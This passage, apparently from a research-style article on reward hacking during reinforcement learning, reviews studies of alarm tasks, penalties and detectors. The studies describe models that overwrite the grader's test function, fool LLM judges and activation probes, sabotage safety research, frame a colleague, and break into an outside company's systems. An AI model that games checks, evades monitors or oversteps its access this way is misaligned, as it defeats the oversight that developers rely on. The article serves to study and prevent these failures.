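These alarms detect cheats that work whether or not the theorem is true, such as invented axioms and bugs in the proof kernel. They don't detect when another theorem in the training set is too weak. Programming tasks with contradictory tests detect grader tampering and hard-coding, but not answer lookup, because there is no correct answer to look up.

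Rewarding an attempt that sets off an alarm would reinforce the cheat. Penalising it is risky too, because the model could learn to recognise alarms and behave well only on alarm tasks. The safest choice is to give every attempt at an alarm task zero reward, whether or not it passes, so that the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO.

### Does discarding caught models select for evasive ones?

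GasStationManager also objected that if designers throw away every model that sets off an alarm, they may be left with models that have "evolved" to avoid the alarms.

Suppose a designer does 100 independent training runs, 20 of which produce a cheating model, and the alarms catch 15 of these. Discarding those 15 leaves 85 models, of which five cheat, so the share of cheating models falls from 20% to about 6%. The objection is right that all five can avoid the alarms, but discarding the other 15 didn't make them more evasive.

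Discarding the models that set off alarms helps much less if nearly every run produces a cheating model. If 96 of the 100 models cheat and the alarms catch 72 of them, the designer is left with 24 cheating models and four honest ones. The designer therefore has to find and close the loophole before training again.

The objection is stronger when the runs aren't independent. If the designer restarts from a saved version that has already begun to cheat, or keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop, the process can favour cheats that the alarms miss. A second set of alarm tasks, not used in these decisions, would help detect this. The worst option is to make the alarm part of the reward, because every update could then teach the model to evade it.

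### Closing the loophole, penalising, dropping or changing the prompt

A designer who has found a cheat can respond in several ways. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared some of them on the loophole described in the previous section, where a model can replace the grader's `run_tests` function with its own. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled.

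An earlier round of experiments with this loophole used three training runs per setting. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. Hacking became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 training steps. The table shows how often the trained models hacked on new problems.

| Response | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Close the loophole | About 0% |
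| Penalise every hack | About 0% |
| Drop every hack from the update | 0.9% |
| Tell the model during training that hacking is wanted, then remove the instruction | From low to nearly total, depending on the run |

In the penalising and dropping rows, the detector was perfect because it used the real tests. A designer with those tests could use them as the reward instead of the faulty grader.

Dropping detected hacks from the update worked slightly less well, even with perfect detection. The model sometimes solved the problem correctly and also replaced the test function. These answers weren't counted as hacks, so they stayed in the update, and the model continued to replace the function more and more often. A penalty also misses such answers, but it pushes the model away from the hacks that are detected.

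Wong and colleagues then used two realistic detectors, with ten runs per setting. They tested a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking when either detector imposed the penalty. With the judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the hack. With the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and later changed its internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score.

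The earlier round had better results, with a penalty from a probe preventing hacking in all three runs. That probe was trained on examples of this kind of hack, while the later one was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from the same environment, it also suppressed hacking, but the model still learned to shift its internal activity when the order of the training data changed.

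A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that were wrong at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These worked as well as or better than realistic detectors with similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to exploit.

Even random mistakes can make hacking worthwhile on hard problems. With a penalty of 3 points and a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

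0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt sometimes gets a penalty by mistake. If the model solves a share *s* of problems and all its honest code compiles, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 + 3*s*. At a solve rate of 35%, that is 1.25, which is more than hacking gets, but below 20% hacking gets more. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking.

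Closing the loophole gives the model no detector to fool, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The designer can run the alarm tasks on each saved version of the model and restart from the latest one that shows no sign of the cheat.

The training data may also need cleaning. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an AI model for office work, warns that choosing training examples by their reward or pass rate can turn a successful exploit into an example to imitate. The model's developers apply the same protections when selecting data as during reinforcement learning.

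### When a learned cheat affects other behaviour

Another reason to prevent hacking instead of correcting it afterwards comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. It found that learning to hack in programming tasks could change how a model behaved elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models in the study went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

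Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, training it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and several loopholes. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model managed trades for a firm and could gain influence by inventing evidence that a colleague had broken the law. The models that learned to hack behaved worse in these tests, but models trained in a patched version of the environment didn't.

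A restriction that makes a hack impossible to sample prevents training from reinforcing it, which also prevents any effect that reinforcing it would have had on the model's other behaviour. The patched environment is some evidence for this, although the result may partly reflect how little the model could learn there. If the faulty tests remained, honest solutions would have failed and the model would have earned almost no reward.

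Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made a similar comparison with open models and ordinary programming problems. Their models learned to hack reliably, but their other behaviour changed inconsistently. In one setting, a 7-billion-parameter model tried to frame its colleague in 65% of tests. Some other models changed little, and a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more prone to misconduct. Restricting outputs may therefore prevent serious side effects, but the size of those effects without the restriction depends on the model and the training.

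Anthropic's study also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy that leaves the hack possible but adds an instruction during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried. In Jose and Stastny's own experiments, the inoculated models still hacked, but they scored very similarly on the other tests to models that had never learned to hack. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learns to associate passing the tests with breaking rules.

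Like the KL penalties, inoculation can work without the designer knowing which loophole the model will find. But it doesn't make the model's solutions more correct, and it can speed up hacking. It may not work for every model either. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

The timing also seems to matter. Jose and Stastny trained other models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. These models described hacking more favourably, but after they learned to hack, they behaved worse than models that weren't trained on the documents. A designer could reasonably close the known loopholes and use an inoculation prompt as a backup for unknown ones.

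### Letting the model report a faulty task

*Occamy-1.0* also describes training tasks that required the model to understand images but gave it no working tool for doing so. The model could earn reward by making up a plausible answer. A restriction might prevent this, but the model would still have no useful way to respond.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether models would report faulty checkers instead of cheating. Eight models attempted nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Some settings gave the models a command for reporting a problem to an independent authority, some gave them a written policy against hacking, and some gave them both. There were 360 attempts in each setting.

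| Setting | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting command | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

A short instruction not to hack, without either of these, gave 16.9%. The models solved about the same share of problems with both measures as with neither, so they weren't using the reporting command simply to give up. Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 correctly identified the fault.

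Two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacks when both measures were in place. The instructions also told the models that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so we can't attribute the 15.0% to the command alone. Because the experiment involved no training, it doesn't show whether a model would keep reporting faults when hacking earned more reward.

Gomez also describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which agents met tasks that were impossible as set up. The agents looked for workarounds and ended up breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

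An output language should include a command for reporting a faulty task. A model writing ordinary code can report a fault in a comment, but a strict grammar would block comments unless the designer had allowed for them. With the command, the model could choose a reason from a fixed list and name the faulty test or assumption. For example, a model that noticed that the answer to one KernelBench problem is always zero could report it.

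A model could exploit the report command itself if the reward for reporting is poorly designed. If every report earned 0.3 and a correct solution earned 1, a model would do better to report any task it expected to solve less than 30% of the time. Only confirmed reports should earn reward. In Lean, the checker can often confirm a report automatically by accepting a proof that the theorem is false or that its assumptions contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions make the theorem easy to prove, so reporting them would have to earn at least as much as submitting that proof.

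A person may need to review faults in programming tasks, which takes too long to do within a training step. When the model reports a fault, the harness could leave that attempt out of the update and set the task aside for review. To teach the model when to use the command, the designer could add tasks with deliberate faults and reward correct reports on them. These tasks should look different from the alarms, because a model that learned to report every alarm task would no longer set any of them off.
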